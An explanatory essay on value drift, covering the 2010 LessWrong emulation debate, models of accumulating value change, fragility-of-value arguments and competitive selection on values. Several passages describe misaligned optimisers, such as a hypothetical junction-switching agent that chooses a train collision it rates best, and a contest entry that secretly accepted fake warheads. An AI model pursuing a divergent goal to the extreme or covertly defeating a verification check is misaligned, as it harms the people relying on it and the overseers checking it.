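# Value drift: whether people can preserve their values across generations and self-modification

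## What value drift means and where the claim began

Value drift is change in what a person, a lineage or a society ultimately cares about that its earlier values did not endorse. The change may be small, as when a student who gives a tenth of her income to charity no longer sees, at forty, why anyone would, or large, as when a whole society stops caring, over a century or two, about something its members' ancestors would have died for. The larger kind of change has led to the strong claim that humanity could survive for a very long time, growing richer throughout, and still lose most of what people now value, because nobody knows how to pass values on in enough detail.

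Much of that claim took shape around 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the future of artificial intelligence. One of the threads where it emerged began as an argument about where to put research money.

### The emulation thread

Many readers of the forum wanted to fund work on Friendly AI, an artificial intelligence whose goals are reliably good for people. In *Hedging our Bets* (2010), a user called inklesspen argued that this might be too hard to finish in time. The designers would have to work out how consciousness functions and what human morality consists of, while somebody with fast enough hardware might produce an unfriendly AI without understanding either. Whole brain emulation looked more straightforward to inklesspen. An emulation, or upload, is a proposed computer copy of a particular human brain that would think as the original did. Since the world already has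 plenty of fairly sane and stable minds, inklesspen suggested copying some of them and speeding them up.

The post compares two worlds. In one, scientists build an AI that they believe to be Friendly, examine it as best they can and give it access to the internet. In the other, they upload a thousand engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and businesspeople. If a few turn out to be sociopaths, the rest can restrain them. Uploads would probably also improve themselves more slowly than a designed machine, which would leave more time to stop the process.

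Inklesspen was concerned that a bad person might get in among the good ones. A thousand uploads guard against that if most of them stay the people they were, an assumption that one commenter challenged.

"People are crazy, and uploads are no exception," this critic wrote, then argued more carefully that getting much more out of uploads than ordinary human work requires making them smarter. That means altering minds that nobody fully understands, and it is very hard to do this without also altering what those minds care about. Keeping their values constant would require a theory of what those values are, precise enough to check that they survived the change, and no such theory exists. Rules of thumb are not an adequate substitute, because they tend to fail in unfamiliar circumstances. So either the uploads stay about as clever as the originals, and little changes, or they improve and their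 values shift along the way. They may eventually become wise enough to stop and work out how to preserve their values, but by then those values will no longer be the ones humans had.

The critic conceded that uploads running at high speed might work out the missing theory, though the same speed would help anyone building something dangerous. Another commenter was more hopeful, and imagined emulations that controlled the world's AI development and spent billions of subjective years on a safe design.

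It is hard to fault this as an argument that emulation could go wrong, but it gives little reason to predict that it will, because the critic offered no evidence that raising a person's intelligence changes what the person cares about. A third commenter, who took the critic's side, made the more modest point that perhaps people can get smarter with their values more or less intact, but nobody knows that they can. The main defender of emulation in the thread granted this and asked how likely the bad outcome was, given that Friendly AI might arrive too late to help. Nobody had an answer, and the third commenter agreed that they differed over a probability and saw no way to settle it.

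Very little of the critic's argument depends on computers, though. Schooling, medicine and ageing also change people whose values nobody can write down, and parents have never had a specification of values to work from. The general claim covers two ways values might survive such changes. One is human-level analysis, which is reasoning about values with ordinary human abilities and no precise theory of what to preserve. The other is unanalysed change, which nobody chose or examined, such as change through upbringing or fashion. According to the claim, neither preserves values in enough detail, and small losses add up because nothing reverses them.

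### Exact and surface preference

The defender of emulation replied that people want the values they would have if they were smarter and had time to think, rather than their current values frozen. Values would therefore change even under a Friendly AI, the defender argued, and making people smarter is the direct way to find out how. The defender added that one of our preferences may be for our preferences to evolve. The critic called this a misuse of "preference", which in this discussion meant the thing that must never change. The two then argued testily over which of them was disputing definitions.

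The critic and the defender meant different things by "preference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes preferences, in ordinary philosophical use, as subjective and comparative, meaning that they belong to an agent who rates one item against another. The ratings need not be complete or lasting, and the defender said their own were messy and had changed a good deal over the years. The critic meant the complete, fixed standard by which a person would judge outcomes on full reflection, whether or not they can state it. The defender proposed calling this "exact preference", and the critic conceded that they had no authority over how the everyday word is used. A person's surface preference is what they now say they want or act on, and it may change as they learn.

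Suppose a woman believes that nobody should lend money at interest, because she thinks the lender grows rich off the poor and gives nothing in return. Then she studies some economics and learns that lenders give up the use of their money and sometimes lose it, and that a loan on fair terms can help a poor family start a business. She drops the belief. Her surface preference about lending has reversed, but she still cares that nobody should exploit the poor.

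Suppose a man used to care about honesty, but after ten years in an office where liars were promoted fastest, he no longer does. Lying has stopped bothering him, though he hasn't learned that it is harmless. At twenty, he would have been appalled to foresee this change in his values, and nothing he has learned since would have reconciled him to it.

The test is whether the earlier self would accept the change, given what the later self knows and enough time to think it over. This is hard to apply. If the woman had thought interest was wrong in itself, whatever it did for the poor, then learning economics gave her no reason to change her mind, and her case looks much more like her brother's. Survey answers record only that both of them changed their minds, so they can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

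Two older terms express part of the same idea. A terminal value is one that a person holds for its own sake, and an instrumental value is one they hold for what it brings about. The woman's rule against lending was instrumental, while her brother's honesty was terminal, assuming he didn't value it merely for his reputation. Only a change in terminal values, including their relative weights, can be value drift. But people can easily misjudge which of their values are terminal. Someone who would rather have £100 today than £110 next year may care less about next year's happiness than this year's, or may doubt that they will get the £110.

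A fixed standard can call for change, so an exact preference doesn't have to mean a frozen world. The defender found it hard to imagine choosing to become an agent who had such a preference. The critic compared a fixed standard to a computer program, whose source code stays the same even though the program does things nobody foresaw when it runs. Someone's exact preference might be that people keep making moral discoveries by their own effort, and a world without such discoveries would fall short of it.

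With the two senses distinguished, the defender could describe three possible outcomes of emulation. It might produce people with a different exact preference, which both sides agreed would be bad. It might produce people with the same exact preference and surface preferences that matched it better, which would be good. The result might also fall between these two, and the defender was willing to accept a little drift if it averted a worse disaster.

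It is less clear whether anyone has an exact preference. The defender doubted it, because examining one's values may change them, and because values may support one another in a circle with no core underneath. If so, there may be several equally good ways to turn one person's wants into a consistent ranking, and no fact about which ranking is really theirs. Value drift can still happen, since the man who stopped caring about honesty has changed under any reasonable ranking. But there is a limit to how subtle a loss one can sensibly talk about, which is a problem for the 2010 claim because it depends on fine detail.

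### Four sources of change

Values can change through learning, random copying error, selection or deliberate manipulation. Commenters on inklesspen's post touched on all four, but nobody distinguished between them.

The woman who studied economics changed through learning, for reasons her earlier self could have followed. The defender of emulation was counting on this kind of change when predicting that smarter people would end up with better values. Learning that alters only surface preferences is not drift.

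Copying error is accidental and has no particular direction. A child might learn her father's respect for honesty but miss that he is also honest with strangers, and her own children would then learn her version. Uploaded minds would face the same problem, since a slightly faulty scan could produce someone subtly different from the original, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Selection is the spread of values whose holders survive, reproduce, grow or copy themselves more than others do. It can change a population's values without anyone changing their mind. Unlike copying error, it has a direction, though not necessarily one that anybody wanted. One commenter argued that a world of uploads would not keep human values for long, because uploads that altered themselves to gather more resources or make more copies would replace those that did not. This gets round the safeguard in *Hedging our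 Bets*, which is that a thousand uploads may be able to restrain a few sociopaths. An upload that copies itself quickly need not be a sociopath, and its neighbours may see no reason to intervene until it outnumbers them.

In deliberate manipulation, someone wants to change another person's values. Propaganda is the obvious example. inklesspen worried about a subtler one, a future in which people live under a powerful and benevolent machine and have to wonder whether it is manipulating them for their own good. Manipulation can feel like learning to the target, who may come away with what seem like good reasons. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the target would keep the new value after finding out how they acquired it.

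Most real changes in values will have several causes. A town might disapprove of money-lending and, three generations later, no longer object to it. Perhaps some residents read economics, some children only half-heard their grandparents' objections, the lending families prospered and had more descendants, and a bank paid for pamphlets promoting lending. It matters how much each cause contributed, because a remedy for one can be useless against another. Better teaching would reduce the errors in passing down the objections, but it would do little about the lending families' larger households and could also help the bank spread its message.

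### Three questions in one claim

The strong claim is that value drift is an existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The argument for this claim has three steps, and a person can accept one and reject the next.

*Do values change in the details that matter?* Nobody disputes that surface preferences change. In an example from a later exchange on the forum, people care less about honour than the ancient Greeks did. They may have stopped valuing honour for its own sake, or they may have found other ways to get what it used to secure, such as safety from their neighbours. Only the first would be drift. Answering the question mainly takes evidence, which has to go beyond what people say they value.

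Whether a change in values is a loss depends on what "values" means. In the critic's sense, a value is an exact preference, and any change to it is a loss by definition because the change is for the worse when judged by the original preference. The critic's argument therefore depends entirely on showing that the exact preference changed. In the everyday sense, the question is open. Some people hold that later revision is good by their present values, an objection a reader raised under another post, *Value Deathism*.

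For value drift to rank with extinction, the loss would have to be both permanent and large enough. A society that has drifted may drift back, or may read its old books and think again. Lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can change it, would rule this out. In the critic's account, drift leads to lock-in because values keep shifting until somebody becomes able to hold their own values fixed, and by then those values are the wrong ones. Writers on existential risk recognise other classes of catastrophe besides extinction, so the survival of the human species does not settle whether the loss is large enough. A permanent change in table manners would not be, but a permanent end to anyone's caring about other people's suffering might be, even if everyone alive at the time was content with it.

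## Why small uncorrected changes could add up to a large loss

In a few sentences of one reply in the emulation thread, the critic argued that the loss could be large. The argument has four steps. A "successor" here can be a child, an institution, an upload or a person's own later self.

1. A person's preference holds a great deal of detail.
2. Losing even a fairly small part of that detail makes the future much worse, judged by that preference.
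3. A successor whose preference differs slightly from the original has no reason to change it back.
4. So deviations accumulate, and the distant future is worth very little by the original preference, even if no single step looked alarming.

"Preference" means exact preference throughout. Unlike an ordinary mistake, a change in preference removes the desire to reverse it. Someone who loses their keys looks for them because they still want them, but someone who has stopped caring about honesty has no wish to start again.

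### Steps that nothing reverses

The defender of emulation objected that nobody knows whether step 4 is true. Human values haven't settled yet, but they might have an attractor, a state that a system tends towards from many different starting points. The critic answered that a system is always stable around a particular point, so people's present values are stable only if something corrects small deviations from them. The critic thought nothing does, and that human values are like a marble on a flat table, which stays wherever the last knock left it, rather than a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom.

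Suppose *x* is how far a generation has moved from its ancestors' starting point on one dimension of value, such as how much people care about honesty compared with kindness. Each generation inherits all of the previous generation's deviation and adds an independent random step with mean zero and variance *s*². These variances add up, so after *n* generations the variance of *x* is *n* × *s*². If each step has a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance after 100 generations is 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the standard deviation is also 1. Better teaching that halved every step would only delay reaching that level until the 400th generation.

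A restoring force, meaning anything that pulls values back towards an earlier state after they deviate, can stop the variance from growing indefinitely. If each generation keeps only a share *r* of the deviation it inherits and then adds its random step, a variance of *V* in one generation becomes *r*²*V* + *s*² in the next. The variance stops growing when the two are equal, at *V* = *s*² / (1 − *r*²). With *r* at 0.9 and the same steps as before, it levels off at 0.01 / 0.19, or about 0.053, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.23. The variance gets 95% of the way there in about fifteen generations and then hardly changes, so it is nearly the same after 100 generations as after 10,000.

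A pull of one tenth per generation is weak enough that people living through it might never notice. Even a pull of one hundredth (*r* = 0.99) would eventually limit the standard deviation to about 0.7.

The model also supports the critic's point about attractors. If values are pulled towards a point 2 units from where they started, they stop wandering but end up scattered closely around 2. An attractor far from people's present values would therefore help the defender only if those people would have reached it by thinking carefully, in which case moving towards it would be learning rather than drift.

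Real steps may also lean in one direction, as they do under selection. A lean of 0.02 per generation adds up to 2.0 over 100 generations if nothing opposes it, but only to 0.2 when *r* is 0.9.

The critic's third step may well be right that a successor has no reason to undo its own deviation, but something else can still undo it. Babies are born with much the same appetites and attachments as babies a thousand years ago, whatever their parents have come to believe, so parents have to teach them the family's peculiarities from scratch. Some of that teaching fails, which pulls values back towards where they were. An upload that copies its own edited mind gets no such fresh start, so the critic's argument is stronger for self-modification than for ordinary generations.

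Some successors do have a reason to change back, because they value being faithful to their ancestors, but they need to know what those ancestors valued. *AGI and Lock-in*, a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, describes how early societies could preserve information only by handing it down, which inevitably corrupted it. Writing helped a lot, and whole brain emulation could one day let people consult an entire preserved mind about their choices. But even a perfect record has no effect on people who don't care what is in it, and the wish to be faithful can drift like any other value.

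The size of *r* is an empirical question, and some of the evidence comes from surveys that follow the same people for years. The number of dimensions also matters, because a random walk along a line eventually returns to its starting point, while a walk on a grid in three or more dimensions probably never does. If preference has hundreds of dimensions, a society with no restoring force is unlikely to return to its earlier values by chance.

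### How much the detail matters

A deviation of 1.0 is only a distance. Whether it is a disaster depends on the first two steps of the argument.

*Complexity of value*, a reference article on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, puts the claim that preference holds a lot of detail in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that could reproduce something. High complexity means that no short set of rules could stand in for what people care about. Another article with the same title supports this with a long list of things worth having for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, fair distribution, freedom, adventure and honour. Many of them don't seem to reduce to one another. One reader of the forum was unconvinced, and thought that only the experiences of sentient beings mattered in themselves. This reader preferred real science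 to imagined science only because of its effects. If this reader is right, there is a much shorter list of values to preserve.

Human values could be very detailed without the details mattering much. The Alignment Forum article illustrates the view that they do matter by pointing out that if you dial nine of the ten digits in a friend's number correctly, you don't reach someone who is 90% similar to your friend. The best-known defence of this view is *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay by LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. It argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals come in reliable detail from human morals and from the standards by which people revise them.

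Yudkowsky supports this claim by imagining minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one piece. A mind without boredom works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. A second mind has the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, when it has done none of these. A third makes real discoveries but has no inner life, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible. He claims that several different losses would each be fatal, but not that every loss would be.

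One objection is that a future of strange beings pursuing strange goals could be marvellous in its own way. Yudkowsky says he would welcome such a future, but he argues that variety, consciousness and discovery are things humans value, and that they won't arise in a universe where nobody wants them. Once they are gone, there is "nothing left to want to" bring them back, which restates the third step of the critic's argument.

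These examples make it easy to believe that losing a whole value could ruin everything, but they are weaker evidence about small changes. In each one, a value is missing completely, and a mind powerful enough to remake the universe acts on the values that remain. Neither condition applies to a great-granddaughter who likes novelty slightly less than her ancestors did.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, proved several theorems about changes subtler than deletion. They were thinking of AI training, but the mathematics applies to any successor that pursues its own values with enough power. They compare a function that scores every possible state of the world by the original values with the successor's version of that function. They ask whether a successor can pass some test of similarity and still drive the original score to its minimum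 as its power grows without limit.

One test limits the share of states on which the two functions disagree. In an example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. It agrees with its human designers about three of them but rates the fourth, in which the trains collide, as the best, so it chooses the collision. Cross and colleagues proved that in any finite world where people regard no state as perfect, a single wrong score can be enough for catastrophe. When states vary continuously, no limit on the rate of disagreement, however strict, rules out catastrophe.

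Another of their tests looks more like drift between generations. The successor still cares about everything its predecessors cared about, and more of each thing is always better, but it may trade them off at different rates. Winter Cross's *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal account of the same work, illustrates this with an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The agent may serve as many meals as the budget allows to people who get no satisfaction from them. In general, the successor might choose any outcome where getting more of one thing means accepting less of another, including whichever of these outcomes its predecessors would like least.

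The theorems establish that such successors are possible but don't show that they are likely. Cross accepts that some of the constructions look unnatural, and that the probability of catastrophe can be as high or low as one likes, depending on which value functions are assumed likely to arise. Cross also notes that limiting the largest gap between the two functions anywhere would exclude the worst cases. If they never differ by more than 0.05, the successor can overrate its own favourite state by at most 0.05 and underrate the original favourite by at most 0.05, so the state it chooses is at most 0.10 worse than the original favourite by the original standard. Cross doubts that anyone could guarantee such a limit in practice.

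The critic's second step therefore depends on what "a small part" means. While a descendant who is slightly wrong about everything does limited harm, one who agrees with us about almost everything could do any amount of harm by being monstrously wrong about one thing.

### Averages and products

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask a related question in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay in MacAskill's series *Better Futures*: how narrow is the range of futures that come close to the best one humanity could feasibly reach? They call a future a "eutopia" if it has at least 90% of that best future's value, and "mostly great" if it has at least half.

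Moorhouse and MacAskill begin with a future that sounds hard to improve on. A hundred billion people are very happy and free to live as they like, war has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They then look for single flaws that could take away most of this future's value without troubling anyone who lives there. Its people might own vast numbers of digital minds and treat them as tools. They might fill the world with blissful beings who achieve nothing, which would be a loss if achievement matters, or with beings who work hard and achieve a lot, which would be a loss if only bliss matters. There might also be too few people, if a larger happy population would have been better. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that any arrangement could lose most of its value on some reasonable moral view, and they don't say which of these flaws are real.

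They suggest that one flaw could do so much damage because the value of a future may be a product of several factors rather than a sum. Suppose there are ten components of value, and a society achieves 90% of what its ancestors would have wanted on each. If the overall score is the average, it is 0.90. If it is the product, it is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. If instead nine components are perfect and one is missing altogether, the average is still 0.90, but the product is zero, as in Yudkowsky's examples.

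Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model draws each factor at random between 0 and 1 and multiplies the factors together. With five factors, the expected average is 0.5, but the expected product is only about 0.03. A one-in-a-thousand future scores about 0.48. A future that does better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, roughly a fourteenth as much.

So it matters a great deal whether value really multiplies. Moorhouse and MacAskill point to individual lives: someone with good health, friends and money who suffers from severe depression may be closer to an average life than to the best ones. This suggests that averaging the components overstates the value of such a life. But the life still has some value, which suggests that simply multiplying them understates it. The product also depends on how finely the components are divided. Counting friendship as two components, loyalty and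 affection, lowers the score in the ten-part example from 0.35 to 0.31, though nothing in the world has changed. The toy model also assumes that the factors are independent. If societies that get one thing right tend to get the others right too, very good futures are more common than the model implies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill have another argument, which doesn't rely on products. If twice as many flourishing lives are always twice as good, an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because humanity could affect some 20 billion galaxies. A mostly great future would have to put most of them to something close to the best use. They argue that most views that put a ceiling on how much good humanity can do are demanding as well, even though a ceiling might seem to let many different futures come near it. If good and bad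 things count separately, each with its own ceiling, then devoting one part in 10²² of a vast civilisation to bad things can be enough to stop it from being mostly great. Views that subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoid this problem, but they have the odd result that a tiny change in the balance can turn a future no better than extinction into a eutopia.

This is a serious case for a narrow target, but it has an implication that is hard to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that, on their view, we should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that seem truly wonderful. Anyone who can't accept that preference has a reason to doubt the scale.

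They also measure value against a different standard than the critic does. In the *Better Futures* discussion thread, Moorhouse warned against imagining that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one must be barren. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might be worth about that much. A future can miss nearly everything that was possible and still keep everything people have now, so a narrow target for eutopia doesn't show that drift would destroy what people already value. It may even be a reason not to hold values fixed, because if present values are somewhat off the target, preserving them perfectly would preserve that error. Moorhouse and MacAskill list this danger alongside that of values drifting into worthlessness.

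### Reasons to think values are sturdier

Small changes in what people care about often make very little difference to what they do. Suppose a society divides its effort between friendship (*F*) and achievement (*A*), with diminishing returns to each, so that the combinations it can reach lie on a quarter circle (*F*² + *A*² = 1). Its ancestors cared about the two equally. The descendants give achievement less weight and choose the combination with the highest weighted sum. The table shows the loss by the ancestors' standard, both if they would have added the two amounts and if they would have multiplied them.

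| Descendants' weight on achievement (friendship = 1) | Loss if ancestors add | Loss if ancestors multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 20% |
| 0 | 29% | 100% |

A change of a tenth causes almost no loss under either rule, just as a short step sideways from the top of a rounded hill barely takes you down. This is somewhat reassuring about any one generation, but much less so if the changes accumulate, because the loss at first grows roughly as the square of the total change. The loss from a small change also depends on how curved the tradeoff between achievement and friendship is. If gaining a unit of achievement always meant giving up exactly one unit of friendship, a weight of 0.9 on achievement would be enough to make the descendants give it up entirely, and ancestors who multiply the two values would lose everything.

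A small change leads to such a large loss only if the successor pursues its preferences to the extreme. Cross and colleagues' theorems describe what happens as power grows without limit, and the minds Yudkowsky describes control everything within their reach. Most societies consist of people who want different things and get in one another's way, and they seldom pursue a single goal to the extreme. It is unclear whether this would protect the values of someone with no share of the power, because people who want different things can still all neglect the same thing.

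People could also rebuild some of the detail after losing it. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer, whose method of scoring positions had about 8,000 parts. Anyone who threw these away could work out something as good by knowing that the aim was to win at chess. Another reader replied that this works only because the parts were means to an end. If Deep Blue had valued the parts for their own sake, a replacement that won just as many games would not have made up for losing them. Rules about lending money may also be means to an end, but the love of a particular kind of music probably isn't.

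Finally, people can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that very few arrangements of metal will fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers tried to build them. Future people might likewise converge on good values, or use trade to reach a future that suits most of them.

### What the conclusion depends on

The random walk and the scoring rules fit together in one model. Suppose that there are ten independent components of value, each drifting in steps of 0.1, and that a component which has deviated by *x* keeps a share *e*^(−*x*²/2) of its worth. That is 99.5% at a deviation of 0.1 and 61% at a deviation of 1. The expected share of the original value that survives after 100 generations is then:

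| | Average of ten components | Product of ten components |
|---|---|---|
| No restoring force | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Restoring force (*r* = 0.9) | 0.97 | 0.77 |

Only one of the four cases is a catastrophe, the one that combines a steep loss with no restoring force. But after 1,000 generations without a restoring force, the average has fallen to 0.30 and the product to less than a hundred-thousandth, while the figures with a restoring force are unchanged. So if nothing pulls values back, the loss eventually becomes large even when measured by the average, and steepness mainly determines how soon. With a restoring force, steepness determines whether the remaining loss is tolerable. If there were a hundred components instead of ten, the product under the same restoring force would be only about 0.08.

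Researchers can't get these facts about people from any model, but they can look for the restoring force in surveys, families and historical records. How steeply value falls is harder to observe, because it depends partly on what the people judging it care about. Reasonable people could disagree about whether an average or a product better describes value in their own lives.

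## How competition and cultural evolution push values

Because selection pushes the same way every time, even a very weak push can transform a population if it lasts long enough.

Suppose two lineages start at the same size, but members of one care slightly more about having children, so it grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster. After *t* years it is *e*^(0.001*t*) times as large as the other. It is about 2.7 times as large after 1,000 years and about 22,000 times as large after 10,000, when it makes up 99.995% of their combined population.

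People living through this would hardly notice it, because in an eighty-year lifetime the faster lineage would grow from 50% of the population to only 52%. Chance could also hide the trend for a long time. If chance events typically shift the gap in growth by a percentage point each year, up or down, then after a century their combined effect is about as large as the accumulated advantage. But the advantage grows in proportion to time, while the effect of chance grows with the square root of time, so after 10,000 years the advantage is ten times as large.

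However, the faster lineage's advantage is only about 3% over a thirty-year generation. The process stops if 3% of its children grow up with their neighbours' values and none of the neighbours' children do the reverse. The effect of selection therefore depends both on who has the most children and on how reliably children take up their parents' values, which researchers have measured.

### Changes that nobody chose

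*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* by Guive Assadi uses the rise of farming as an example of competition changing human life in a way that most people would probably have rejected. Farming gets more food from a piece of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and usually won fights with foragers over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers ate worse than foragers and had more disease. Assadi points out that because nobody decided on farming, it wasn't really a mistake, though the writer Jared Diamond has called it the worst in human history.

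This is good evidence that competition can change how nearly everyone lives, but weaker evidence that it changes terminal values. The first farmers may have wanted much the same things as their foraging grandparents, such as food, children and their neighbours' respect, but had to farm to get them.

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future might still be good. The definition excludes both compromises that disappoint everyone a little and competition set up on purpose, as in a well-regulated market.

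If technology stops advancing, the same practices may stay advantageous indefinitely, and competition may settle into an equilibrium that nobody can leave. Competition might also change what people want. Gaining enough control to stop competing would then not help much, because whoever gained it would already have the altered values. The critic in the emulation thread had the same fear about uploads.

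In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined uploads competing in an advanced economy. Humour, play, music and idle conversation take time and may bring no advantage, so uploads that gave them up could drive out those that didn't. In a darker version, uploads replace parts of their own minds with more efficient components supplied by specialists, until the economy is complex but nobody in it is conscious. Bostrom concluded that, under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent such an outcome, by changing which kinds of mind prosper.

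In Assadi's version, digital minds evolve to be better at their jobs. They might concentrate harder and enjoy their work more, or they might become more afraid of doing it badly. Employers would get the same output either way, so competition alone gives no reason to expect the happier result. All this is speculation, and the loss of consciousness is especially hard to assess, since competition would preserve consciousness if thinking well requires it.

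The economist Robin Hanson predicts more generally, in *On Evolved Values* (2021), that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they want descendants. Evolution has always favoured creatures that act as though they wanted as many descendants as possible, but in humans it has produced this behaviour through a jumble of habits and desires, such as lust, hunger and affection for babies, which works badly in unfamiliar surroundings. Someone who knows that they want descendants can work out how to get them anywhere.

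He thinks this holds under almost any social arrangement. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their rules, people will evolve to please mobs. If a world government decides who may reproduce, people will evolve to gain influence over it. Spreading something one likes does not make it last either. A person might get the whole world to use more purple, but its use will eventually decline if the habits and abilities that made them promote it are dying out.

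Assadi accepts that choice and imitation currently matter more than selection. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and the restrictions probably cost them money. Old constitutions and religions survive even though they aren't obviously the most competitive ones available. But Assadi gives two reasons why this may be temporary. First, income per person is now far above subsistence, which leaves people free to do unprofitable things. If there is a limit to how much wealth a given stock of resources can yield, population growth could eventually bring income back down. Second, technology changes so quickly that no practice has time to take over before conditions change again. If technology stops changing, the most competitive practices will have enough time to take over.

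### Ways to escape

Assadi describes three conditions, any of which might let people choose their future instead.

A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but nobody wants to see spread. No world government has ever existed, but societies have tended to get larger, and one might form by agreement or conquest. Britain went from about 1% of the world economy to about 15% after industrialising first. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country that already has 15% to roughly 95%. The government would also have to last, and even a million years is a small part of the time the Earth can support life.

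Separate powers might coordinate even without a world government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by dividing the water into numbered spots, drawing lots for them and moving along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also worked together to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Coordination is harder when a deal changes the balance of power. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they consider giving it 60% of the disputed territory. The other country can't be sure that its rival won't use the new territory to demand more. Machines that enforce treaties might solve this if both sides could trust the engineering, but a 2015 programming contest suggests that such trust would be hard to establish. Contestants had to write software for verifying nuclear warheads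 that looked innocent but secretly accepted fakes, and the winning program accepted an object containing very little fissile material.

Coordination would also be easier if people came to want the same things. Better social science might resolve some of their disagreements about facts. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives a reason not to infer too much from the wide agreement that health, wealth and autonomy are valuable. These are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different terminal values can all want them. Once people have plenty of them, they may find that they disagree about what to use them for.

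Finally, defence might be so much easier than attack that people can ignore their competitors. Some foragers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will likewise put groups of galaxies out of each other's reach. It is unclear whether anything will provide such protection sooner.

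If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi doesn't supply numbers. Someone who put the three probabilities at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would have to accept at least a 21% chance of an evolutionary future, provided that humanity doesn't first go extinct or lose control to AI. To get that lower bound below 1% with three equal probabilities, they would have to give each escape nearly an 80% chance of working even after the previous ones had failed. This is an effective way to show that dismissing an evolutionary future takes a lot of confidence.

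People shouldn't necessarily try to escape these pressures on their values. A world government could become a tyranny with no outside rivals to expose or replace it. Hanson thinks that only a civilisation-wide government could stop values from evolving, and that a society which stopped changing would probably rot. He would rather let values keep evolving.

### Does selection favour selfishness?

The lower bound depends on the assumption that unrestrained competition always changes values. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed a similar claim in 2013, developing an idea that Assadi traces to Carl Shulman.

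On one view, selection favours patient people, whether they are selfish or kind. Suppose one woman wants to fill the universe with happy people, and a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself. If she starts making people happy straight away, he will take everything while she is busy. So she gathers and defends resources just as he does, and spends them on happiness later. Similarly, patient investors end up with most of the money, and people who care how their country will be governed in a hundred years will put their influence into that while others pursue this year's victories. Christiano expected preferences about one's own near future to die out, and thought that most of people's long-term preferences were altruistic.

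Christiano argued that evolution has produced so much selfishness partly because animals don't plan backwards from distant goals. They have drives that happen to make them multiply. Humans can plan, but even the most far-sighted parents can extend their influence only by raising children who are poor copies of them. Long-range goals therefore don't survive reproduction, and selection has had little chance to act on them. Because this explanation relies partly on value drift, his optimism depends on that drift ending.

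Hanson partly agrees with this. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, he predicts that our descendants will take much longer views than we do. But he complains that people who claim to take long views today spend their time debating what they want and give little thought to what competition will allow.

A commenter objected that Christiano was also assuming that people would soon build agents able to keep their values, that they would do so while they still had altruistic values to pass on, and that such agents could survive against cruder competitors. Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He thought people would probably handle this, but put the chance below 90%.

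The patient woman also faces a problem about when to spend her wealth. Suppose she and her rival earn the same return, but she gives away 0.1% of her wealth each year. After 10,000 years, his fortune is about 22,000 times hers. If the competition never ends, she can match him only by never spending anything on making people happy. Her values would then survive but have no effect on the world. She needs a date after which her share is safe, which brings back Assadi's third escape, a strong defensive advantage.

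She may not be able to copy him even in the meantime. If enslaving people is the quickest way to expand, she won't do it. A rival that wanted only to expand would be even harder to compete with. It could burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, while she would want to leave most of the galaxy for people to live in. They couldn't agree to slow down either, because the rival loses nothing it cares about by racing.

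Much of Christiano's argument survives these objections. He showed that surviving competition is different from valuing survival, which weakens the case that evolution will leave only beings who care about nothing but reproducing. But his argument applies to values only to the extent that their holders can postpone acting on them, and some values, such as refusing to enslave people, can't be postponed.

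### Whether values and competition will separate

If agents could make exact copies of their own values, competition might stop affecting values. Rivals could still fight over resources, but each one's successors would share its values. The values present when exact copying became possible would shape everything afterwards.

One reason to doubt this is that checking successors' values takes effort. Suppose two firms are designing machines to replace their managers. One insists that the new managers share its founder's love of craftsmanship, and spends two years testing them. The other accepts any manager that makes the firm grow, so it installs them at once. The second firm gains an advantage from not minding what its successors value. Someone who copied themselves into distant places where they couldn't supervise the copies would also gain an advantage from not minding what the copies valued.

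Carelessness also has a disadvantage, because a firm whose successors turn out quite different has not really reproduced itself. The values that do best may therefore be ones whose holders care somewhat about faithful successors, but not enough to spend the resources that perfect copies require. Small errors would then continue, and selection could act on the differences they create. How far this went would depend mainly on the resources needed for accurate copying. If copying accurately took almost none, the careless firm would gain almost nothing from its carelessness.

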